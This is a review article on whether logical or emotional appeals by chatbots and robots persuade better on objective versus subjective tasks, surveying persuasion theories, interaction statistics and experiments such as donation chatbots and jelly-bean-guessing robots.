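# Logical and Emotional Persuasion by Chatbots on Objective and Subjective Tasks

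## Logical and emotional appeals, objective and subjective tasks

A conversational agent is software or a robot that holds a dialogue with a person. If the dialogue is in text, the agent is usually called a chatbot. Most current chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to reply to what a person types. Older chatbots, and many of the robots in laboratory studies, follow a script. Both kinds can try to change someone's mind about things such as a physics problem, a tax policy or a gift to charity.

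Researchers have mostly compared two kinds of persuasion. A logical appeal offers facts, evidence or reasoning, and an emotional appeal tries to arouse feelings such as pity, guilt, fear or hope. A natural guess is that logical appeals work better on questions that have a right answer, and emotional appeals on matters of opinion, taste or generosity. Testing that guess takes more careful wording, and usually many more participants, than testing which appeal works better overall.

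### The appeals

The distinction between logical and emotional appeals goes back to Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, he held that a speech can persuade through the speaker's apparent character, the feelings it stirs in its hearers, or its argument, which are still called ethos, pathos and logos. He also thought that people are most easily persuaded when they suppose something has been proven. On the encyclopedia's reading, the speaker's deductions need only connect, or seem to connect, what the audience already believes with the desired conclusion. A logical appeal is therefore logical in form, though its facts may be false and its reasoning poor.

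For chatbots, it is useful to separate out a fourth kind, the relational appeal, which relies on the bond between the person and the speaker. The four invented chatbot lines below all ask for five dollars for a local food bank.

| Appeal | What it relies on | Invented line |
|---|---|---|
| Logical (logos) | Facts, evidence, reasoning | "The food bank gets eleven meals out of five dollars, so your gift would feed a family of four for most of a day." |
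| Emotional (pathos) | Feelings about the matter at hand | "Tonight a boy on your street will say he isn't hungry, because he has seen the cupboard." |
| Relational | The bond with the speaker | "I've loved talking with you. It would mean a lot to me if you gave five dollars." |
| Credibility (ethos) | The expertise or character of the speaker or a source | "Independent auditors give this food bank their top rating." |

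Many studies classify appeals to the relationship between speaker and listener as "emotional". So does EBSCO's *Theories of Persuasion* (2021), a reference overview that counts creating an emotional attachment with the listener as pathos. The word therefore covers very different things. *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) collected 1,017 online conversations in which one person tried to get another to donate to the charity Save the Children. Its emotional category includes engaging stories and attempts to elicit empathy, anger or guilt. In *It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess*, an experiment with robots and a jar of jelly beans, the emotional strategy was the sentence in the title. The robot delivered it with its hands clutched to its chest, according to U of T Engineering, the University of Toronto faculty where the work took place. That sentence asks for a favour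 and arouses no feeling about jelly beans, so its success would be weak evidence that a story about a child in a war zone raises money.

"Logical" has a similar problem, because supplying facts is different from reasoning validly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told language models to argue by giving people information, then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, which they call information density. A conversation can have high information density without containing a sound argument. An EBSCO article, by contrast, defines logos as the clear construction of an argument, but later describes numerical evidence as highly logical.

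Emotional wording, true facts and valid inference can each be present in an argument without the others. "Sometimes flu vaccines don't work; therefore vaccines are useless" starts from a true premise and draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) includes it as a sample fallacy. The study took bad arguments and added a sentence of storytelling or imagery, or swapped in loaded or vivid words, while otherwise leaving the arguments unchanged. Some messages labeled "logical" contain little evidence and no inference. The jelly-bean robot's logical strategy was to say that its computer vision system could detect a certain number of beans, which is arguably an appeal to the system's credibility.

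Sorting real sentences is harder still. Wang and colleagues' coders labelled a report that violence had killed or injured 1,000 children as an emotional appeal. That seems fair, since the number is meant to horrify, but it is also evidence of need. Their examples of the logical appeal include "You should feel proud of the decision you have made today", a classification that is hard to defend. The coders agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement, was above 0.70 for every category), but coders can agree on a rule that classifies sentences oddly. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) avoided choosing a single category by having a language model score every message on logos, pathos and ethos separately. Each score runs from 0 (absent) to 2 (dominant), so one message can score high on two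 of them.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. A chatbot can mislead with statistics as well as with emotional appeals, so labeling an appeal logical or emotional, or a task objective or subjective, doesn't show whether the appeal is manipulative.

### The tasks

An objective task is a question or decision with an answer that someone can check. A subjective task depends on values, taste or feeling. Most of what people argue about falls between the two.

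Estimating the number of jelly beans in a jar is a highly objective task, because someone can open the jar and count them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* These are nearly as objective, since they have correct answers, but students who tried them without help got about half right, no better than guessing. A task can therefore be objective even when the person doing it has no way to check an answer on the spot.

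Disputed facts come next, such as whether a vaccine is safe or a conspiracy took place. These questions have answers, but a person may reject the evidence or distrust its source. Policy opinions involve both facts and values. Someone deciding whether a city should ban cars from its centre has to consider factual questions, such as how many accidents a ban would prevent and how much trade shops would lose, and then weigh safety against convenience, which statistics alone can't settle. A chatbot that changes this person's opinion with statistics may have changed only their factual beliefs, so the result isn't evidence that statistics change people's values.

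Personal decisions are further toward the subjective end. Moore and colleagues had some participants bring their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. Matters of taste and charitable giving are the most subjective. An example of taste is "Dogs are better than cats", which Moore and colleagues used as a topic for neutral conversation. Giving also involves facts, such as whether a charity delivers the meals it promises, but people can accept all the facts without being obliged to donate.

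Aristotle's own examples fall in the middle of this range. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he saw rhetoric as useful for matters that cannot be known precisely, such as whether to invade a neighbour's territory. His theory was therefore not mainly about questions with an exact answer, such as how many beans are in a jar.

Studies also apply the words "objective" and "subjective", or near-synonyms, confusingly to three different things: the task (as above), the basis of the person's existing attitude, and the appeal. Psychologists call the basis of an attitude cognitive when it consists mainly of beliefs and affective when it consists mainly of feelings. For example, a man might refuse a flu vaccine because needles frighten him. Whether the vaccine lowers his risk of flu is an objective question, but his attitude has an affective basis, and a chatbot might appeal to him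 with trial results or with a story about his grandchildren. The task, the attitude's basis and the appeal can each vary independently, so a claim about one is not evidence about another. Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Will you donate money to a chatbot?*, describe the logical strategy in a donation experiment as an "objective task", but the term refers to the appeal, since the task is a donation throughout.

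### The outcome measures

Attitude studies usually ask people how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues take the average rating after a persuasive conversation, subtract the average in a control group that had none, and report the difference in percentage points, meaning points on this scale. An effect of 10 points is an average shift, which could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot. It does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. Percentages that compare two effects are different from these points. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than a written message from the same model, which made the conversation 41% more persuasive.

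On questions with two possible answers, researchers can count how many people end up with the persuader's answer. Some would switch anyway, because they were guessing. Jones and colleagues allow for this with a chance baseline of (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's initial confidence from 0 to 1. The baseline falls from one half for someone with no confidence to zero for someone who is certain. It averaged 40% on the questions that mattered most in their first experiment, so a switching rate of 60% on those questions would be 20 points above chance. They also record change in confidence, which can be large even when a person doesn't switch, as when someone goes from 90% sure of an answer to 55% sure.

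Donation studies measure either the share of people who give or the average gift. Wang and colleagues had participants privately type in how much of their task payment they would donate. Some studies ask people how persuasive a message was. These ratings are easy to collect but hard to interpret. The higher-rated of two messages may change minds less, even if, among the readers of any one message, those who rate it higher also change their minds more. For example, readers might rate a moving story seven out of ten and shift their opinions by two points, but rate a dull page of figures five and shift by four.

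Persuasion can also affect attitudes and actions differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) had language models urge British adults to sign real petitions, and measured both support for the petition and signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. In a second study, the correlation across eight persuasion strategies was 0.18. Supplying information about the issue was among the best of these strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for gaining signatures. Both correlations are rough estimates because they rest on so few points, and the eight strategies differed little in how many signatures they gained, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, it isn't safe to assume that the appeal that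 changes more minds also gets more people to act.

This matters when comparing tasks. If one experiment counts switched answers on physics questions and another counts dollars, subtracting one result from the other makes no sense.

### What "it depends on the task" requires

Testing whether an appeal's advantage depends on the task requires four averages on the same outcome measure, one for each combination of appeal (logical or emotional) and task (objective or subjective). Suppose an experiment produced these changes in agreement, in points relative to a control group (the numbers are invented).

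| | Logical appeal | Emotional appeal | Logical minus emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective tasks | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Subjective tasks | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The quantity of interest, which statisticians call an interaction, is a difference of differences:

(logical − emotional on objective tasks) − (logical − emotional on subjective tasks) = (12 − 6) − (7 − 5) = 4.

The logical appeal's lead is 4 points bigger on objective tasks than on subjective ones, but it leads on both, so a designer who wanted the most persuasive chatbot would choose logic for either. The best appeal would depend on the task only if the emotional appeal led on one of them. If the logical appeal scored 3 instead of 7 on subjective tasks, the emotional appeal would lead there by 2 points, and the difference of differences would grow to 6 − (−2) = 8.

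Subtracting twice also removes any overall difference in how easily people are persuaded on the two tasks. People may be easier to persuade on physics puzzles, where they have little at stake, than on politics. If this adds 5 points to both cells in the same row, for example, the result doesn't change. Comparing a logical appeal's 12 points on puzzles with an emotional appeal's 5 points on politics, from two separate studies, doesn't remove this difference and could mislead a reader.

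The difference of differences is estimated less precisely than the average difference between the appeals. Suppose N people are split equally among the four cells, and let σ be the standard deviation of their individual scores. Each cell average then has a variance of σ²/(N/4), or 4σ²/N. Variances of independent averages add up whether the averages are added or subtracted, so the difference of differences has a variance of 16σ²/N and a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 4σ/√N. The average difference between the appeals, (6 + 2)/2 = 4 points in the table, uses the same four averages but halves the total. This divides the variance by four and gives a standard error of 2σ/√N, half that of the difference of differences. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample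 size to estimate an interaction* (2018) reaches the same factor of two.

In the table, the average difference and the difference of differences both happen to be 4 points, so the sample sizes required to detect them can be compared directly. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. With an invented σ of 25 points, that takes 1,225 people for the average difference and 4,900 for the difference of differences. The title's factor of 16 applies when the interaction is only half as large as the average difference, which would take 19,600 people. An experiment with 1,225 people would then have about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and statistically significant estimates would on average be more than three times too large. A true reversal makes the interaction easier to detect. With the 3 in place of the 7, the difference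 of differences is 8 points and takes only 1,225 people to detect, while the average difference falls to 2 points and takes 4,900.

Researchers with too few participants often conclude that an interaction "worked" because one effect is significant and the other isn't, a shortcut described by Data Colada, a blog on research methods. If 1,225 people produced exactly the averages in the table, the 6-point lead on objective tasks would be about three standard errors from zero and clearly significant, while the 2-point lead on subjective tasks would be about one standard error from zero and not significant. But the 4-point gap between those leads would have a standard error of nearly 3 and could easily be chance, so the results wouldn't show that logic works only for objective questions.

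## What theories of persuasion predict

Four theories bear on whether the more persuasive appeal, logical or emotional, depends on the task. According to the matching hypothesis, facts work best on attitudes based on beliefs, and emotional appeals work best on those based on feelings. The machine heuristic is the rule of thumb that machines are accurate and impartial but lack feeling, which should lead people to trust a chatbot's arithmetic but discount its sympathy. In the social-response account, people treat machines much as they treat one another. In the information account, people are persuaded mostly by relevant new facts, whatever the topic. Proponents rarely make a prediction for every combination of appeal and task, so the entries below are inferences.

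| Account | Objective tasks | Subjective tasks | Does the better appeal change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching hypothesis | Logical strong, emotional weak | Logical weak, emotional strong | Yes |
| Machine heuristic | Logical strong, emotional weak | Logical moderate, emotional weak | No |
| Social response | Both work as they would from a person | Both work as they would from a person | Only if it does between people |
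| Information | Logical strong, emotional weak | Logical strong if facts bear on the issue, weak on pure taste; emotional weak | No |

Three of the four accounts predict that logical arguments will persuade people more than emotional ones on objective tasks, so finding this on physics problems would be poor evidence for any one of them. The accounts differ more on subjective tasks, but the machine heuristic and the information account both still favour logic. An experiment could tell those two apart by keeping the words the same and changing who people think wrote them.

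### Matching the appeal to the attitude

The matching hypothesis predicts that an emotional appeal will work better on someone who refuses a flu vaccine because he is afraid of needles, while trial results will work better on someone who refuses because he has read that the vaccine rarely works.

Edwards (1990), in *The Interplay of Affect and Cognition in Attitude Formation and Change*, tested this by creating new attitudes. Participants encountered unfamiliar things, such as ideographs and new tastes, and were given either a feeling about them followed by information, or the reverse. Whichever came first served as the basis of the attitude. Edwards then challenged the attitude by emotional or informational means. Attitudes based on feeling changed more under emotional persuasion, while those based on information changed equally under both. This happened whether or not people could consciously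 perceive the source of the feeling. Strictly speaking, the results support only half of the hypothesis, since informational persuasion had no advantage when the attitude was based on information.

Fabrigar and Petty (1999) created attitudes by having people read about either emotions or beliefs, and also found that matched appeals were more persuasive. Haddock and colleagues (2008) matched messages to people's general inclinations. Emotional messages worked better on people who seek out strong feelings, and factual ones on people who enjoy thinking hard. In a robot experiment by Alam, Johnston and colleagues (2021), *Would you trust a robot with your mental health?*, an emotional appeal backfired on people whose attitudes were based on logic.

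But Millar and Millar (1990) found the reverse. In their work on familiar things such as popular soft drinks, information did more to change attitudes based on feelings, and emotional arguments did more to change attitudes based on beliefs. *Effects of Experience on Matched and Mismatched Arguments and Attitudes* (Millar, 1992) sets out the competing explanations. Millar and Millar argue that people resist a matched argument because it attacks the way they have thought about a thing, which provokes them to argue back. Someone who loves the taste of cola has a ready answer to the claim that it tastes horrible, but may not dispute a remark about its sugar content, which was never part of why they liked it. However, while a fact that seems irrelevant may escape rebuttal, it isn't obvious why it should then change anyone's mind.

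Edwards reasoned from the purpose an attitude serves for the person who holds it. If someone holds an opinion because it expresses who they are, a message has to address that motive to persuade them, and a matched message is more likely to address it.

Millar proposed that both results could be right, because Edwards studied new attitudes and Millar and Millar studied well-established ones. On this view, a matched argument can overcome a weak attitude, but people with a strong attitude can think of enough counterarguments to reject the argument. To test the idea, he had 42 students solve either one or five examples of each of five kinds of puzzle while paying attention to how the puzzles made them feel. The students rated how much they liked each kind, then read two messages that contradicted their rating. One was about facts, such as how clear the puzzles' directions were, and the other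 was about feelings, such as whether the puzzles gave people confidence.

The effect of message type depended on experience (p = .03). The factual message changed attitudes more among students who had solved five examples than among those who had solved one, while the emotional message's effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. Millar concluded that emotional arguments persuaded the inexperienced students more than factual ones did, but the follow-up tests he reported compare the groups under each message, not the messages within each group. The students' stated agreement with the messages showed no effect. This reconciliation is plausible, but the support for it is thin because the study had only 42 participants and covered only affective attitudes.

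If Millar's view is right, though, it matters a great deal for chatbots. Many political opinions that rest on feeling have also been held for years, and on Millar's view facts should work better than emotional appeals against those. The information account predicts the same, for a different reason.

Extending the prediction from attitudes to tasks also requires assuming that people's views rest on beliefs when a question is objective and on feelings when it is subjective. The "Yes" in the table depends on this assumption, which often fails. The vaccine refuser is one counterexample. Millar's puzzles are another, since each had a correct answer but the attitude he measured was liking. Someone facing an unfamiliar physics problem may have only a guess and no attitude for an argument to match. If Edwards's asymmetry holds, the row should instead show a tie on objective tasks and an advantage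 for emotion on subjective ones. The difference of differences would still be positive, but a chatbot would gain nothing by choosing logic for objective questions.

### What people trust machines with

The machine heuristic is about the speaker, so the evidence for it mostly compares machines with people. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 participants on when consumers rely on algorithms. People trusted algorithms more for tasks they saw as measurable, such as giving directions, than for tasks they saw as matters of intuition, such as recommending a romantic partner. In an advertising experiment, 1.8% of people clicked on an ad for financial advice from a human and 1.6% on one for financial advice from an algorithm. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%, so the algorithm's disadvantage was 1.6 percentage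 points for dating and 0.2 for finance. However, a click indicates whose advice someone wants to hear, and people may resist advice they sought out.

The effect depends on how people see the task, which a few words can change. Castelo and colleagues asked participants to rely on an algorithm's forecast of a stock index, and described stock prices as driven either by numerical indicators or by feelings. Reliance was 0.41 with the first description and 0.22 with the second. When participants had first read that algorithms can make art and understand emotions, it fell only from 0.40 to 0.36. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Boston University's summary of the same research, reports that a dating ad calling quantifiable data the best way to choose a partner drew more clicks for the algorithm than a neutral ad did.

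Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini (2022), in *Social influences in the digital era*, measured influence more directly. In Study 1, 156 participants saw pictures of between 138 and 288 white dots for seven seconds each, too briefly to count them. They then saw two estimates on the same screen, one labelled as a human's and one as an AI's, before giving their own. One estimate was always 15% too high and the other 15% too low. The researchers swapped the labels for about half the participants, so neither source was more accurate overall. They scored conformity (how far people go along with a source) as

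|participant's estimate − source's estimate| / participant's estimate,

where a lower score means more conformity. Suppose a picture has 200 dots, the AI's estimate is 230 and the human's is 170. A participant who answers 215 scores 15/215, or 0.07, for the AI and 45/215, or 0.21, for the human. On average, participants conformed more to the AI.

In Study 2, 102 participants rated how well two concepts, one supposedly from an AI and the other from a human, fitted each of a series of evocative images. This time they sided more with the human. Together, the studies seem to show that the preference reverses with the task. However, they used different participants and measures, so the gap between human and AI influence in one can't be subtracted from the gap in the other. Hertz and Wiese (2018), whose work Riva and colleagues review, found a somewhat different pattern, in which people conformed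 equally to humans and machines on an analytical task but more to humans on a social one.

Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, tested both kinds of task in one experiment. They showed 354 adults in South Korea the same opinions under either human names or the names of well-known AI services. The tasks ranged from estimating the number of blue shapes in a picture to judging a stranger's personality. On an index where 1 means moving all the way to the average of the opinions shown, the AI's lead was about 0.06 on objective tasks and 0.03 on subjective ones. The difference between those leads was not significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.09. That range includes both a slightly larger AI lead on subjective tasks and a small human lead on them, so the experiment neither confirms the reversal nor rules it out. An exploratory comparison found a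 clear AI advantage only for objective judgments about things, such as the blue shapes, as the machine heuristic would predict.

The heuristic may also be weakening. Antoniou (*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, 2025) had people evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had written them, and found no evidence of a bias against algorithms. Castelo's participants answered in or before 2019, when few people had held a long conversation with a machine. People who have since seen a chatbot write a decent condolence letter may no longer think machines can only calculate.

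None of these experiments varied the type of appeal. Participants mostly saw a number, a concept or an ad with no argument for it, so applying the results to logical and emotional appeals takes some guesswork. The heuristic should make a machine's statistics more credible and its professions of feeling less credible. Relational appeals should lose the most credibility, because "It would make me happy" is hardly a reason to do anything if the listener thinks the speaker can't be happy. A story about a hungry child doesn't depend on the storyteller having feelings, so it could work just as well from a machine. If it does, the "weak" in the table is too pessimistic for that kind of emotional appeal.

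### Treating machines as people

According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the social-response account, known as "computers are social actors", people respond to AI socially even though they know it has no real intentions. For example, they may be polite to a voice assistant. If this extends to persuasion, a chatbot's guilt trip or flattery should work roughly as well as a person's.

*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) offers some evidence that language models and humans are about equally persuasive. Its 200 participants discussed or read about controversial policies in Hebrew and adopted the views of each to a similar degree. But this doesn't show that people respond to machines socially, because participants might have responded to the same arguments for the same reasons, regardless of who made them.

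Social psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people follow others who may know the answer, from normative influence, where people follow others to fit in or stay on good terms. Relational appeals, especially guilt, rely on normative influence. According to *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (2026), machines reliably exert informational influence, especially on hard or hurried tasks, but their normative influence is inconsistent. In classic line-judgment experiments, where a group gives an obviously wrong answer, people generally did not conform to robots and avatars unless these had strongly human-like features.

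In *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity*, Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022) had people make perceptual estimates while exchanging advice with human and computer partners. Confidence affected changes of mind with both kinds of partner, but the need to reciprocate, by yielding to a partner who had yielded to them, affected people only when the partner was human.

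Riva and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lucas and colleagues (2019) in which people did a subjective task, ranking ten artworks by importance, and then discussed the ranking with an artificial agent. The agent's informational tactics changed their answers, but its normative tactics didn't. Lee and colleagues found that people who felt more socially excluded conformed less to AI, and found no such relationship for human opinions. If people conformed to machines to gain acceptance, we might expect those who felt more excluded to conform more.

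These results count against the strong version of the account, which says that social pressure from a machine works as well as pressure from a person. They count less against emotional appeals in general, because none of these experiments tried to arouse pity or fear about the question at issue. The account predicts that whatever pattern holds between people will also hold with chatbots, so it doesn't by itself rank logical and emotional appeals. Anyone who accepts both the account and the matching hypothesis should expect matching from chatbots too.

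### New facts and careful thought

According to the information account, a chatbot persuades by telling people relevant things they didn't know. The best-known support for this account comes from research on conspiracy beliefs, which, according to some influential theories, resist evidence because they meet psychological needs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier counterevidence had failed because it was too weak and generic. They had 2,190 believers discuss their own conspiracy theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with tailored evidence, and belief fell by about 20%. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that beliefs that meet a psychological need change only when a message addresses that need. However, the study doesn't establish that evidence persuades better than emotional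 appeals, because it didn't test conversations built on them.

Other results support this. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a later study in which belief in conspiracies fell whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI, which suggests that content matters more than source. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that chatbots in election experiments lost more than half their persuasive power when researchers barred them from using facts.

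The account predicts that logical appeals will work better than emotional ones on policy questions as well as physics, because policies have consequences that people can learn about. This advantage should shrink when there are fewer relevant facts, so a logical appeal should do little to change someone's mind about whether dogs are better than cats. When an emotional appeal does succeed, the account's defenders can say that the story gave people new information. This makes the account difficult to refute unless an experimenter holds the facts constant and varies only the emotion.

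It also assumes that people take the facts in. Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, from psychology, describes when they do. People who have the motivation and ability to think about a message judge it on its merits (the central route). Otherwise they rely on a cue that takes little effort to use, such as whether they like the speaker (the peripheral route). In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed students a magazine ad with strong or weak arguments, endorsed by sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. Argument quality mattered more to students who had a reason to care about the product, and the endorser mattered more to those who didn't. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found something similar with a message that made either two or six arguments. Students who expected to discuss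 the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments, whether or not the communicator was likable. Students who expected to discuss something else changed their opinions more when the communicator was likable, and the number of arguments made no difference.

In the model, the central and peripheral routes differ in how carefully people think about a message, and either route can involve logic or emotion. A patient can think carefully about whether a fear of surgery is warranted, and a reader who pays close attention to a moving story can learn what a policy does to people. Someone can also accept a paragraph of statistics without reading it closely, because it looks scientific. The jelly-bean robot's appeal to its computer vision system may have worked this way. Alam and colleagues came close to treating the central route as logical and the peripheral route as emotional when they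 sorted opinions about robot psychologists, classing gut instinct as affective and the weighing of pros and cons as cognitive.

So the model makes no general prediction about which appeal is more persuasive, but it does suggest a problem with comparing objective and subjective tasks. People may care more about giving away their own pay than about counting beans. If they do, the tasks differ in how carefully people think as well as in whether there is a right answer, and either could explain a difference between the appeals. The model does seem to apply to chatbots. *Would an AI chatbot persuade you* (Chen, Yin and Gong, 2025) surveyed 530 chatbot users and found that both central and peripheral cues were related to their intention to take a chatbot's shopping recommendations. However, stated intentions are weak evidence about what persuades people.

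### Arguing back

Counterarguing, which Millar and Millar used to explain why mismatched appeals can win, depends on whom people think they are talking to. Tomaino and Jung had an AI try to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that participants who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own position, and were more persuaded. The proposed explanation is that people find it satisfying to change someone's mind but think an AI's mind won't change, so they don't try to change it. Since arguing for one's own view tends to strengthen it, people who don't argue are easier to persuade.

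Three variations support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded. It also shrank when they gave participants the explicit goal of persuading their partner. Using a one-way message removed the relative advantage, which suggests that experiments with a scripted speech could miss an effect that appears in conversation.

The findings fit poorly with the social-response account, since people behaved differently once they believed the speaker was a machine. They also don't fit a pure information account, under which labeling the speaker as an AI shouldn't matter. But they help explain why facts might be especially persuasive from a chatbot, if people rebut fewer of them. They support the machine heuristic only indirectly. The label mattered because an AI seemed impossible to persuade, and that effect doesn't require the AI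 to seem accurate or unfeeling.

If matched appeals lose to mismatched ones because they provoke counterarguments, and people argue less with an AI, then matched appeals should lose less often when an AI makes them. Edwards's pattern, which supports the matching hypothesis, should therefore be easier to find with a chatbot than with a human persuader. Tomaino and Jung's account doesn't settle this, because they varied the speaker's apparent identity but not whether the message appealed to facts or feelings. A test would need to present the same emotional and factual messages as coming from a human or an AI, and aim them at both emotion-based and fact-based attitudes.

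## Experiments with scripted chatbots and robots

Before language models could hold a conversation, researchers compared logical and emotional appeals by writing a script for each and having a chatbot or robot deliver it. The main experiments date from 2016 to 2024. This early evidence comes mostly from small samples, and the machines were far less capable than current chatbots.

Scripts make an experiment easier to control because everyone who hears the emotional appeal hears the same one. Anyone can also read the script afterwards and judge whether the appeal is actually emotional. But a script can't answer an unexpected objection, and a few lines of text may not represent logical or emotional appeals in general.

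### Chatbots with a person behind them

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person types or selects the supposed machine's replies. *Are You Convinced?* (Adler, Iacobelli and Gutstein, 2016) used this method to promote Tai Chi through a web chat. The hidden person had four strategies, which were positive and negative versions of emotional and rational appeals. Participants were more interested in learning Tai Chi after the chat than before it, and 69% of them printed a flyer with more information. Positive emotional appeals persuaded people more than rational appeals did.

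Whether to take up Tai Chi is a subjective decision, so this result fits the natural guess that emotional appeals work better on subjective tasks. However, only emotional appeals with a positive tone had the advantage. The result doesn't show that emotional appeals in general beat rational ones, and it doesn't support using fear to persuade people. Adler and colleagues suggest only that the positive emotional strategy may be the most effective. A wizard who knows which strategy is in use may also unintentionally put more warmth or effort into one of them. And since a person did the persuading, the study is as much evidence about persuasion between people over chat as about persuasion by machines.

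Novozhilova and colleagues had the wizard, a hidden researcher, follow a script strictly. Students at a private university in the northeastern United States opened a mock-up of an animal charity's website and chatted with its assistant. The plain version of the assistant had no name or picture. The personified version had a robot avatar, introduced itself as Benji, and claimed to love animals and to have worked for the charity for two years.

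According to the logical script, only about 4.1 million of the 6.3 million pets that enter American shelters each year find a home, and donors had helped the charity treat, place or speak up for 20,653 animals. The emotional script described a rescue in which the charity's staff had to amputate a cat's infected leg, then mentioned the charity's work against cruelty and asked for more help. The scripts therefore differed in how much information they gave about the results of a donation, as well as in how much emotion they were likely to arouse.

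After the chat, participants rated the chatbot on qualities such as competence, warmth and sincerity, and said how much they had enjoyed talking to it. The plain chatbot with the statistics received the best ratings. Adding Benji lowered the ratings when the chatbot used statistics (p = .03) but made no significant difference when it told the cat story (p = .48). Novozhilova and colleagues explain this with the machine heuristic, since statistics suit something that looks like a machine.

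The appeal had no significant effect of its own on these ratings (p = .09), but this p-value may not test the appeal's average effect across the plain and personified chatbots. It comes from a regression that also includes the interaction between appeal and personification. Unless researchers centre the variables first, the coefficient for the appeal in such a model gives its effect at only one setting of personification.

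The donation results provide little evidence about either appeal. The researchers told participants before the chat that they would enter a raffle for $10, and the chatbot asked how much of the money they would give to the charity. About 82% offered all of it and 5% offered nothing. The average was $8.66, so even a perfect appeal could have raised it by only $1.34. It was also easy for participants to offer money they might never win.

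Personification had no significant direct effect on donations (p = .70). The statistical model includes the type of appeal only as a possible influence on how people see a personified chatbot, so it doesn't estimate whether statistics or the cat story raised more money. The paper still suggests that a plain chatbot with a logical appeal may be more appropriate for fundraising, but it bases this advice on how much people liked the chatbot, and people who like a chatbot may not donate.

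The sample is another reason for caution. The researchers recruited 86 people but kept only the 76 who passed a check on what they had noticed about the chatbot. Dropping people after random assignment can make the groups differ in ways unrelated to the scripts.

A German system took a different approach to the problem of mismatched scripts. *EVA 2.0* (Rach, Weber and colleagues, 2021) describes two virtual characters that argue with each other in front of a user, using arguments extracted from written reviews. The researchers chose reviews because users were unlikely to have strong views about what was being reviewed. Each character can follow a logical or an emotional policy. The logical policy learns good moves in a formal game of argument by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. The emotional policy picks the next move to fit the character's current emotion, which changes in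 response to the user's feedback.

Both policies draw on the same stock of arguments, so comparing them would come closer to isolating the style of persuasion than comparing statistics with a story about a cat. But winning a formal game against another program doesn't show that a policy gives a listener good reasons. The emotional policy also adapts to the user, which is an advantage separate from emotion. Rach and colleagues built the system to make such comparisons possible, but their paper describes the system and doesn't provide evidence that either policy persuades better.

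### Jelly beans

The strongest early evidence that an emotional appeal can persuade people comes, unexpectedly, from an objective task. In *It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess*, participants estimated a number of beans after two robots, Leia and Luke, each suggested a different number. The robots drew on ten strategies based on research into how people get one another to comply. Some were friendly ("Please, will you use my guess"), but in at least one, the robot told participants they would be idiots to choose any other number.

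The two most successful strategies were the emotional plea in the study's title and the logical claim about computer vision, which the robot made while pointing repeatedly at the jar as if counting. According to U of T Engineering, lead researcher Shane Saunderson had assumed that the logical strategy would work best, but the emotional one did slightly better.

A narrow win in this study is weak evidence. An even split of the 200 participants across ten strategies gives 20 people for each, or 40 if both robots tried to persuade at once. Picking the best of ten also favours lucky results. If all ten strategies worked equally well, the top one would still score about 1.5 standard errors above the average by chance. The researchers called the study exploratory and concluded only that the emotional and logical strategies deserved more research.

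Saunderson and Nejat (2022) followed up in *Investigating Strategies for Robot Persuasion in Social Human–Robot Interaction*, repeating the guessing game with only the two leading strategies. One robot used an emotional or a logical strategy, while the other behaved neutrally as a control. The emotional strategy influenced people's answers significantly more than the logical strategy or the neutral behaviour did, which makes luck a much less likely explanation for the first result. People in business, engineering and the physical sciences moved closer to the robots' suggestions than people in the life sciences and humanities did. Age and gender made no significant difference.

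The meaning of the result is less clear, because the experiment compares a request for a favour with a robot's claim about its own computer vision. Participants who can't count the beans can't check that claim, and they have just heard a second robot suggest a different number, so pleasing the cute robot may be as reasonable a way to choose as any other.

People may also write down a number without believing it. They lose nothing by changing a guess about jelly beans unless something depends on it, so the robot may have changed their answers but not their beliefs. Paying participants for accuracy, or asking them again in private after the robots had left, would help to show whether their beliefs had changed. If the emotional robot's advantage disappeared when money was at stake, that would suggest participants had only been polite. It would be much more surprising if the advantage persisted,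 because the robot's plea would then have changed how many jelly beans people thought were in the jar.

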